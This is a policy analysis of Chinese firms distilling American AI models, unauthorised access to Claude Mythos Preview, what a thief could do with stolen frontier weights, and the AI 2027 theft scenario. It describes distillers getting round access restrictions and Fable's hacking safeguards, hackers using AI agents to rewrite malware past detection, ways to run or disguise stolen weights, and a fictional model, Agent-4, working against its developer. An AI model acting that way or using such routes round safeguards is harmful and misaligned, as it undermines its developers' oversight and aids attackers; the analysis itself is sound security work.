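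| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | none | no figure | |

Some of these exchanges had uses other than training. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as the work of their own models, and kept at least some of them for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, which is closer to employing Claude as a programmer than to copying its abilities.

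The relaying exposed data from the Chinese companies' customers to Anthropic. The data included surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, sent by a user who probably had links to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. The users who sent it thought they were dealing with a Chinese model.

OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts. In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that got around its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Google published its own report at about the same time, describing one case in which attackers sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts.

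OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, gives more detail about a later campaign. The operators tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests aimed at extracting this reasoning in a burst on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

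OpenAI connected the core of the distillation activity to people associated with Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this, and the company did not disclose how many requests succeeded. Independent researchers had shown in July that such extraction was possible at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their attacks stopped working after they warned the companies.

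### Washington's accusations and the replies

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum called NSTM-4. The memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns through coordinated accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

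The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios conceded the copies lack the originals' full abilities. But he warned that they could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes his claim that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the copies.

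The memorandum promised cooperation with American companies. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that it also needed measures to limit distillers' access to advanced chips and hold them accountable. A day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

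In July the dispute turned to a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop it (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The Treasury did not explain what these watermarks were, according to Dir.bg's *Дистилацията на AI модели не обяснява успеха на китайския Kimi K3*.

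The dates count against the strongest version of this accusation. Fable became public on 1 July, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. According to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute argued that nobody could collect enough data, train such a strong model and release it in that time. Two weeks might still have been enough to add some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, since MiniMax had once switched to a new Claude model within a day.

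Older Claude models are a more likely source. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by Claude, but some of it could have come from the public internet.

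The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), issued on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed many of the American models involved. They concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The section on attribution does not present the evidence for these conclusions.

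Parts of the agencies' lists are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had published the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025, so the agencies may have meant later updates. Moonshot's list includes a version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

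The agencies also said that Moonshot took significant data from Fable for K3. Anthropic's September account does not support this. It describes Moonshot sending its requests overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry was right that the practice is widespread. Elon Musk, for example, has testified that his company distilled OpenAI's models to develop its chatbot, Grok.

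Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks with the Americans in July. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The six accused companies did not immediately comment on the advisory (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

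Some critics suspect that the accusations are partly lobbying. Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy that it already supported and that holds back its competitors. Fudan University (2026) complains that American companies have recast a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but it is illegal to use stolen payment cards and login details to obtain a model's answers.

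Although they are rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic both report that Chinese developers queried their models through disguised accounts. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to ask for their logs. There is much less public evidence of what the developers gained from the queries.

### What the copying added

The best evidence is what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a new American rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027.

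On this account, losing access to American models' answers delayed Z.AI by perhaps a month, and losing access to chips could delay it longer. One anonymous source is thin evidence, and Z.AI released a different model, GLM-5.4, in the same month, but the explanation is plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that obstacles to distillation mainly affect the later training that refines a model for particular tasks, while limits on computing affect pretraining. If he is right, distillation gives a head start of weeks or months on some models, and its benefit depends on having chips.

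Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks distillation matters less and less. He argues that it mainly transfers a model's style, and that the most advanced abilities come from reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to run through another company's servers. He adds that if copying were enough, everyone could build a model like K3.

DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows that a student model can also learn to reason from a teacher model, at least when the developer has the teacher's full written reasoning. Chinese developers also used Claude to write tasks and grade answers, which helped them somewhat with reinforcement learning itself. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it published no figures.

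The Chinese companies' own research must explain a large part of their progress. Researchers who doubted the claims about K3 pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Hancock expects that Chinese progress would slow but continue if American models stopped improving.

American companies can also make their models' answers less useful to distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the security agencies advise companies to secretly give suspected distillers altered answers or answers from a weaker model. The distillers would then have to check what they collected, as Soviet physicists had to check the reports from Los Alamos. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers.

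A student model does not inherit its teacher's safeguards. It learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and a developer looking for useful answers has reason to discard those. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because the student also picks up general reasoning. The student's developer can add its own safety training, so it shares responsibility if the model lacks safeguards.

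According to Anthropic, Zhipu specifically tried to copy hacking skills from other companies' models before it released GLM-5.3. It first tried Fable, but Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking hindered it. It then collected answers from another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade them. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much those answers contributed to GLM-5.3's lead in hacking among open models, but because Zhipu published the weights, criminals could get any benefit without querying the American models themselves.

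Evidence of military use is more limited. American officials said in September that distillation strengthens China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters investigation, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of American models. This is evidence that the training took place, but not that any weapon or operation works better because of it. The camera records from Chengdu are not evidence of such an improvement either, because that user was unknowingly using Claude itself through Moonshot.

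### Two weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement. The group belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for unreleased AI models.

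One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's models. The group then guessed the new model's online address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. That pattern had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training material for AI developers. Mercor was one of many victims of a supply chain attack through LiteLLM, a free program for connecting software to AI models. The breach might have been more useful to a rival developer than to the group, since a rival could learn from Mercor's files what its clients were teaching their models.

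Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to try new models and intended no harm. The group gave Mythos simple jobs, such as building websites, and avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Anthropic's later findings are consistent with the group's story. In its September account, covering December 2025 to August 2026, the company said it had found no malicious hacking with Mythos and no attempts to distil Mythos Preview. Anthropic could report only what it had detected, and it is not publicly known whether the company had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it.

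Criminals have done far more with stolen access to weaker Claude models. Anthropic reports that hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, took a company's key to an AI service. One of the hackers used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A developer can cancel a key or a login, so the advantage from unauthorised access can end before the intruder would have had an equivalent model anyway. If R is the date on which the developer cuts off access, the head start becomes:

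head start = max(0, min(E, R) − W)

For the Discord group, W is 7 April. If Anthropic cut off their access when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, the head start was 14 days. With stolen weights there is no R, and the head start lasts until E.

Every request to Mythos also passed through servers that Anthropic or its contractor could monitor. If they kept the records, investigators can read what the group asked and what the model answered, and work out much of what the group gained. They would have no such records if the group had stolen the weights and run the model on its own computers.

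A hostile group could have done serious damage in two weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed the simulation. After Anthropic closed the account, the group would still have had any attack software the model wrote and known about any unrepaired flaws it found.

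## What a thief could do with a stolen frontier model

Anthropic could shut out the people who got into Claude Mythos Preview, but it could not have stopped a thief from running a stolen copy of the weights.

Nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and no confirmed case seems to have come to light in the year since. The report warns that stolen weights carry the same risks as open ones, possibly with none of the precautions a developer takes before publishing a model. Any account of the consequences is an estimate, but it can draw on companies' explanations of how to run the largest open models and on testers' measurements of what closed models do with their safeguards switched off.

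### What it takes to run the model

Stealing a frontier model would save a thief hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens at the time. The thief would still need some accelerators, some knowledge of machine learning and perhaps details of the model's design that are not in the weights, but Nevo considered these minor obstacles.

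*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) predicts that the thief would save this much in only some cases. The largest models of 2026 need expensive hardware to produce even one answer.

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, so the best guide is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only about 103 billion of them for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them must stay in the accelerators' memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, but the model runs on fewer. AMD (2026), a chip maker, loaded K3 onto eight of its own accelerators, each with roughly 300 gigabytes of memory, and had it answer a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. AMD did not publish speed figures.

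If a stolen model were about the size of K3, an actor with 10,000 accelerators could run:

10,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 156 copies in the way Moonshot recommends, or 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 slower ones.

AMD's settings allow each copy to handle up to 64 requests at once, so 156 copies with the same limit could work on almost 10,000 tasks in parallel.

A criminal group would have to manage with far less hardware. At the 2023 price of $25,000 each, eight accelerators would cost $200,000 and 64 would cost $1.6 million, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. Newer chips can cost more.

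The thief could also rent computing power. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lets customers upload their own weights and then runs the model for them. K3 goes through the same steps as any other custom model, so a thief could try to pass off stolen weights as its own work. The cloud company might discover the weights, delete them and give its records to the police. The thief would still have the file and could start again elsewhere, but each discovery would delay it and might reveal its identity.

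The thief also needs a program that combines the weights correctly. AMD published instructions for K3 on the day the weights came out, and Moonshot had worked with hardware companies and programmers to prepare for the release. Even so, some users with older Nvidia chips ran short of memory, apparently because one popular program copied part of the model onto every chip instead of dividing it up. A thief would get no help from the developer and would have to write or adapt the program, unless it had stolen that too.

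A thief could get some clues about how to run the model from the weights file. K3's weights come in 497,220 blocks, and AMD used the file's labels to work out how to divide them among its chips. The thief could also use an open model to help with the programming. Moonshot reports that K3 wrote from scratch a working compiler that translates code into instructions for accelerators. A competent team might need about a month to get a stolen model running, and less if it had the developer's code.

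### Seizing a data centre

An adversary could obtain the weights and the hardware together by taking over a data centre where the model runs. Any site that runs a model like K3 for customers must hold at least one complete copy of the weights in memory. The site also has the accelerators and working software, so the adversary might be using the model within days. The adversary would have to keep the machines running, though, because accelerator memory loses its contents without power and the stored copies may be encrypted.

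A government can take over a data centre on its territory without using troops. It can order the owner to hand over control, perhaps in secret, much as Russia's security service can demand data. If the staff stay at work, the government gets their skills as well.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The order only restricted access, but a hostile government could use similar powers to demand a copy of a model.

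Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. This limits what a hostile government elsewhere could take. But some of that computing power is abroad, in data centres that American companies use, and an adversary would need to take only one large site to get 10,000 accelerators.

Unlike a quiet theft, an open seizure alerts the developer at once. The developer can then warn likely targets, and chip makers can stop sending spare parts. A government could get the hardware and keep the seizure secret by issuing a secret order to the owner.

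### Hacking

Hacking is the use most thieves could manage, because one copy of the model can search software for flaws and the victims are already online.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared K3 with leading closed models, after switching off the closed models' safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models completed the British institute's 32-step network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one of ten.

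The institutes also gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most capable closed models used an average of 20 flaws to run code of their own choosing, while K3 did so with none. A criminal who stole one of those closed models in July could therefore have attacked browsers in ways that K3 would not have made possible. Open models have improved since then, which may have narrowed the gap, but closed models have improved too.

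Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes another test, by the security company Irregular, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products, including mobile devices. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems in a real incident that July. The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026) cites people familiar with the breach as saying that it took hours and that a skilled human would typically have needed a couple of weeks.

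Attackers already achieve a lot with weaker models. In its September misuse report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers who spy for the Russian state. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection again. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

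Criminals worked just as fast. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, the hackers used one stolen token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

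Anthropic selected these as its most notable cases, and it cannot know what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. The cases show that hackers can misuse a leading company's models without stealing any weights, which reduces the added harm of a theft. But all the hackers used Anthropic's less capable models. The company says that safeguards greatly reduce the ability of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to do harmful hacking tasks, but a thief could remove those safeguards. The added harm would therefore come from being able to use Mythos in private for as long as the thief likes, instead of a weaker Claude model until Anthropic closes the account.

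Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords, and argue that AI does not yet give attackers a way into well-maintained networks. Irregular's test gives reason to doubt this will last, because installing every update does not protect against a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

### Biological and chemical weapons

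Using a stolen model to plan a biological or chemical attack would take little computing, so a small group could consult a single copy for months. The group would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the attempt could fail for lack of any one of them. A state with a weapons programme already employs specialists, so a stolen model would probably help it less.

Nevo worries more about thieves who would use a model "to do something terrible" than about countries that want an economic advantage. When the developer releases a better model, the stolen one loses economic value, but any weapon built with it remains just as dangerous.

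A theft would also make such a plan harder to discover. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the company could detect this partly because it runs the model itself. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had been running stolen weights, investigators would have needed other evidence, such as an unusual purchase of materials.

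The size of the added harm from a stolen model is much less certain for biology than for hacking. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in, but they have only indirect tests for biology, like those OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

### Surveillance

Surveillance is mainly useful to governments, because they can collect large numbers of messages, images and records. It also takes far more computing than planning a single attack. Suppose a security service wants a model to read a billion messages a day, with an average length of 50 tokens. At Moonshot's standard price for K3, $3 per million tokens of input, this would cost:

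1,000,000,000 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000 × $3 = $150,000 a day

That is about $55 million a year, which many governments could afford. But they could use K3 itself, or a smaller and cheaper open model, since finding messages that criticise the government does not require a frontier model.

Anthropic's account includes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. A government that uses Claude for this reveals its targets to an American company, so it has a good reason to want its own model. An open model would give it the same privacy as a stolen one. Stolen weights would be more useful only for harder work, such as connecting scattered clues about one person, and only until open models caught up.

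### Selling access, selling the weights and publishing them

In the short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a stolen model would make much money. He argues that a state such as Russia could not offer the model to the public as cheaply as OpenAI because it has fewer accelerators and could not spread its costs over as many customers. An unreleased model might sell well at first, but he expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief.

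Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after launching K3 because it lacked computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If a well-known developer with a popular model can run out of accelerators, a thief would find it hard to serve a large market.

His argument is weaker for customers whom OpenAI would turn away. A criminal service could charge them high prices for hacking help without competing with OpenAI, and could profit with a few hundred customers and a few dozen accelerators. Its competitors would be open models with their refusals removed, which are free to download.

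A company with enough hardware might instead present the stolen model as its own, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did with some of Claude's answers. Banerjee describes one way to catch this, in which the developer trains a model to respond distinctively to a secret passphrase, then types the passphrase into any service it suspects.

A thief who sells the weights doesn't need accelerators. Banerjee suggests that another country might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts that the weights are worth that much. Open models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer would have as much trouble as the thief in making money from the model or learning how to build a better one.

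He assumes the only buyers would be countries racing to build the most advanced AI. But an intelligence agency or a ransomware gang might also pay for several months of better hacking, the skill in which open models are furthest behind. The price would probably fall after the first sale, because every buyer could resell the model.

Ransom may be the easiest way for criminals such as ShinyHunters to make money from a stolen model, though Banerjee does not discuss it. An AI company could lose a great deal if its model were published, so it might pay a large sum, but it could never be sure that the thief had deleted every copy.

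Publishing the weights requires only an internet connection. Banerjee thinks hackers who believe all models should be open might do it, but that a state probably would not, because other countries might find out and that would badly damage its diplomatic relations. He may be too confident about states, since the Shadow Brokers remain unidentified after the NSA leak. A secret passphrase would let the developer recognize a published model, but not identify the thief. A state with too few accelerators to make much use of the model could still publish it to hurt an American company.

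Publishing the model could be the worst of these outcomes for the public. The thief would give up its advantage, but every other hostile actor would get the model on the same day. The harm would spread more slowly than it did with EternalBlue, which ran on an ordinary computer, because a model as large as K3 needs at least several large accelerators. But people would soon compress or distill the model into smaller versions.

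### Speeding up AI research

Banerjee notes that a thief could learn a model's architecture from stolen weights, but little else about how to build the next one. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since the thief could ask it about them. A reader of his essay replied that current models don't reveal how their developers trained them, and that their training data probably doesn't include this information.

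The model might be more useful for AI research. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it greatly speeds up work on AI. His example is a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it and get the same boost.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of work. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on making programs run faster on accelerators. It also says K3 took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Moonshot chose these examples to advertise its model, so they probably show K3 at its best.

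The gain depends on how much of the research the model can speed up. If everything went five times faster, six months with the stolen model would produce 30 months of work, a gain of 24 months. But researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and a better model cannot make a training run finish five times sooner on the same chips. If it speeds up only half of the work, the overall speed becomes:

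1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.7 times the original

A thief would then do ten months of work in six. Accelerators running the stolen model also can't be used for experiments. Only a state or company with thousands of accelerators and its own researchers could benefit much, and such an actor may already have a model nearly as good.

Nevo said in 2024 that stolen models might advance an attacker by years. That estimate seems too high for a released model, because open models now follow within months. A gain of years remains possible with an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research, because the thief could use it to build a better model, and use that one to build the next. Banerjee adds that companies would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance. A patient state would then have a reason to wait for a model that could speed up research this much.

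### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose someone steals a model on the day its developer releases it and needs one month to get it running. If an equivalent open model appears three months after the release:

head start = 3 − 1 = 2 months

In cybersecurity, where open models are six to seven months behind, the same theft gives a head start of five to six months.

A theft three months before the release adds three months to the thief's advantage. If the theft happens two months after the release, the thief has no general advantage, because it finishes preparing just as the open model arrives.

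| Time of theft | Model starts working for the thief | Head start in general ability | Head start in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | Two months before release | 5 months | 8 to 9 months |
| Day of release | One month after release | 2 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Two months after release | Three months after release | None | 3 to 4 months |

These figures apply to actors who cannot buy access to the released model or who need it without its safeguards. Anyone else could buy access on the day of release, so for ordinary work they would gain no head start by stealing the model that day, and only two months by stealing it three months earlier.

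Moving any of the dates by a month changes the head start by a month, so the least certain date matters most. Setting up the model probably takes almost no time for an adversary that seizes a working data centre, and about three months for a team that has to write its own software. For a theft on the day of release, the general head start is therefore three months with the fastest setup and none with the slowest. Which ability is measured matters slightly more, since the head start is two months for general ability and up to six for hacking.

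For an unreleased model, the release date can matter more than either. If a thief takes the model a year before its release, the open equivalent arrives in month 15 and the head start is 14 months. For hacking, the head start is 17 to 18 months. Defenders would also have had no chance to use the model to repair their software, unless the developer had given them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

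This calculation assumes that open developers always match a closed model a fixed time after its release. They might catch up sooner, since much of their progress does not depend on what American companies release. They might also take longer. Epoch AI warned in July that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were such large advances in hacking that earlier gaps might not show how long open models would need to match them.

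How much work an actor can do during its head start also depends on how many copies of the model it can run. A gang with 64 accelerators, enough for one copy, and a six-month head start in hacking gets six months of work from the model. An adversary that seizes 10,000 accelerators on the day of release, and has the model running almost immediately, gets a general head start of only three months. But it can run 156 copies, which gives it 3 × 156 = 468 months of work, 78 times as much as the gang. One copy may be enough to shut down a hospital, but an actor would need the data centre to watch a whole population or speed up a national research programme.

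## How theft could change the contest between the United States and China

A state with thousands of accelerators could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) is the best-known account of how this might happen. Published in April 2025, it is a forecast written as a story in which China steals the most advanced American model. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and one of its authors is a former OpenAI researcher. It presents the story as one of many possible futures.

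### A theft in February 2027

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its government begins to merge the country's AI companies into one project around DeepCent and builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so the leadership has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

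In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 by January 2027, which triples the pace of its work on better training methods. OpenBrain keeps the model for its own use, but China steals the weights in February. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House, which sends military and intelligence staff to strengthen the company's security. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI developer, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

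By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it is working at half the pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while OpenBrain has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, and others want to act against Taiwan. China also has good reason to want an arms-control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail. The White House considers giving other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres.

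In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands the problem. Others object that DeepCent is just two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. The scenario has two endings from this point. Humans keep control in the one where OpenBrain slows down and lose it in the one where the race continues.

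The story's figures weaken the objection to a pause. At half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in the last two. It might need less if its research sped up as its models improved, but the safety team would probably have more than two months to investigate.

### Assumptions and revisions

The story assumes that OpenBrain's security can't stop a determined state, that China's government makes advanced AI a national priority, and that the stolen model is good enough at research to be worth the risk. Dean (2025) defends the first assumption in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story. He expected leading American companies to be able to protect their weights against criminal gangs by 2026, but not against states. Security professionals he polled at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model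 before 2030, though people who attend such workshops may be more worried about theft than other experts.

In August 2026 the forecasters checked their story against events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. Counting from April 2025, this would move the theft from February 2027 to some time between the spring and late autumn of that year. The forecasters still thought 12 per cent was a reasonable figure for China's share of computing power. One general index put Chinese models about four months behind, though they suspected the true gap was larger. They also thought security at OpenAI and Anthropic was weaker than they had predicted.

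Their forecast about China's government has been less accurate. They titled the part of the story set in mid-2026 "China Wakes Up", but by August they saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies or made computing power for them a very high priority.

Some researchers doubt that China is trying to win this kind of race. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and do not aim for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Lohn (2026) told a US commission that he agreed the two countries seem to be running different races. He still thought China might steal weights, training methods or chips, because this would help its own industry and reduce American companies' markets and influence.

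If Chan is right, a theft is less likely to set off the events in *AI 2027*. A government that mainly wants better factories and hospitals can use open models for most purposes. But its goals could change if it saw an American company's models greatly speeding up research.

The story has also been criticised for its slant. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that an arms race with a Chinese company drives the plot and that only American AI has a chance of being aligned, or reliably pursuing the goals its developers intend. Concern about safety then always favours an American victory. The criticism is partly fair, although the American model also turns against its makers. The scenario's writers say they were predicting events, not recommending them. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, kept the theft in a later scenario by another writer, *What Happens When Superhuman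 AIs Compete for Control?*, published in January 2026.

### When the stolen model does research

Stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Stealing an AI model that can do AI research could give a thief a more lasting advantage, because the model could help build the next one, which could then help with the one after that. The theft would also reduce the time the leading developer could spend on safety tests before its rival caught up.

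A simple calculation shows how. Let G be the leader's lead, measured in months of research at the pace people manage without AI. Let v be the follower's speed as a multiple of that pace. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after:

longest safe pause = G ÷ v

If the leader is 12 months ahead and the follower works at the ordinary pace, the leader can safely pause for up to 12 ÷ 1 = 12 months. Now suppose the follower steals a model that triples the leader's research speed, as Agent-2 does, and takes a month to get it running. The leader does three months' worth of research in that month, so its lead is now 3 months. If the follower then works at half the leader's speed, as DeepCent does, it moves at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, and the longest safe pause is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 months.

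More accelerators would help the leader recover by letting it run more copies of the model and, more importantly, more experiments. In this example, the lead grows by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 months every month, so after six months it is back to 12. But the follower is still faster than it was before the theft, so the leader can now pause for only 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months. A second theft would cut the lead again, and the extra accelerators would not prevent it.

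*AI 2027* gives some support to the view that computing power matters more than theft. DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two, but its models end up further behind in what they can do because research has sped up. In early 2026 OpenBrain's methods improve at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, so a six-month lag equals about nine months of ordinary research. By June 2027 they improve at ten times the ordinary pace, so a two-month lag equals about 20 months. These figures cover only improvements in methods, which account for about half of AI progress in the story.

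Estimates of how much AI speeds up research today vary widely. According to the August update, employees whom Anthropic surveyed in April 2026 thought AI made their programming about four times as fast. The research group METR measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study that it believed underestimated the effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates a speedup of about two times. Programming is only part of AI research, so the speedup for research as a whole is probably smaller. A thief today would therefore gain much less than DeepCent does from Agent-2.

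That could change soon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

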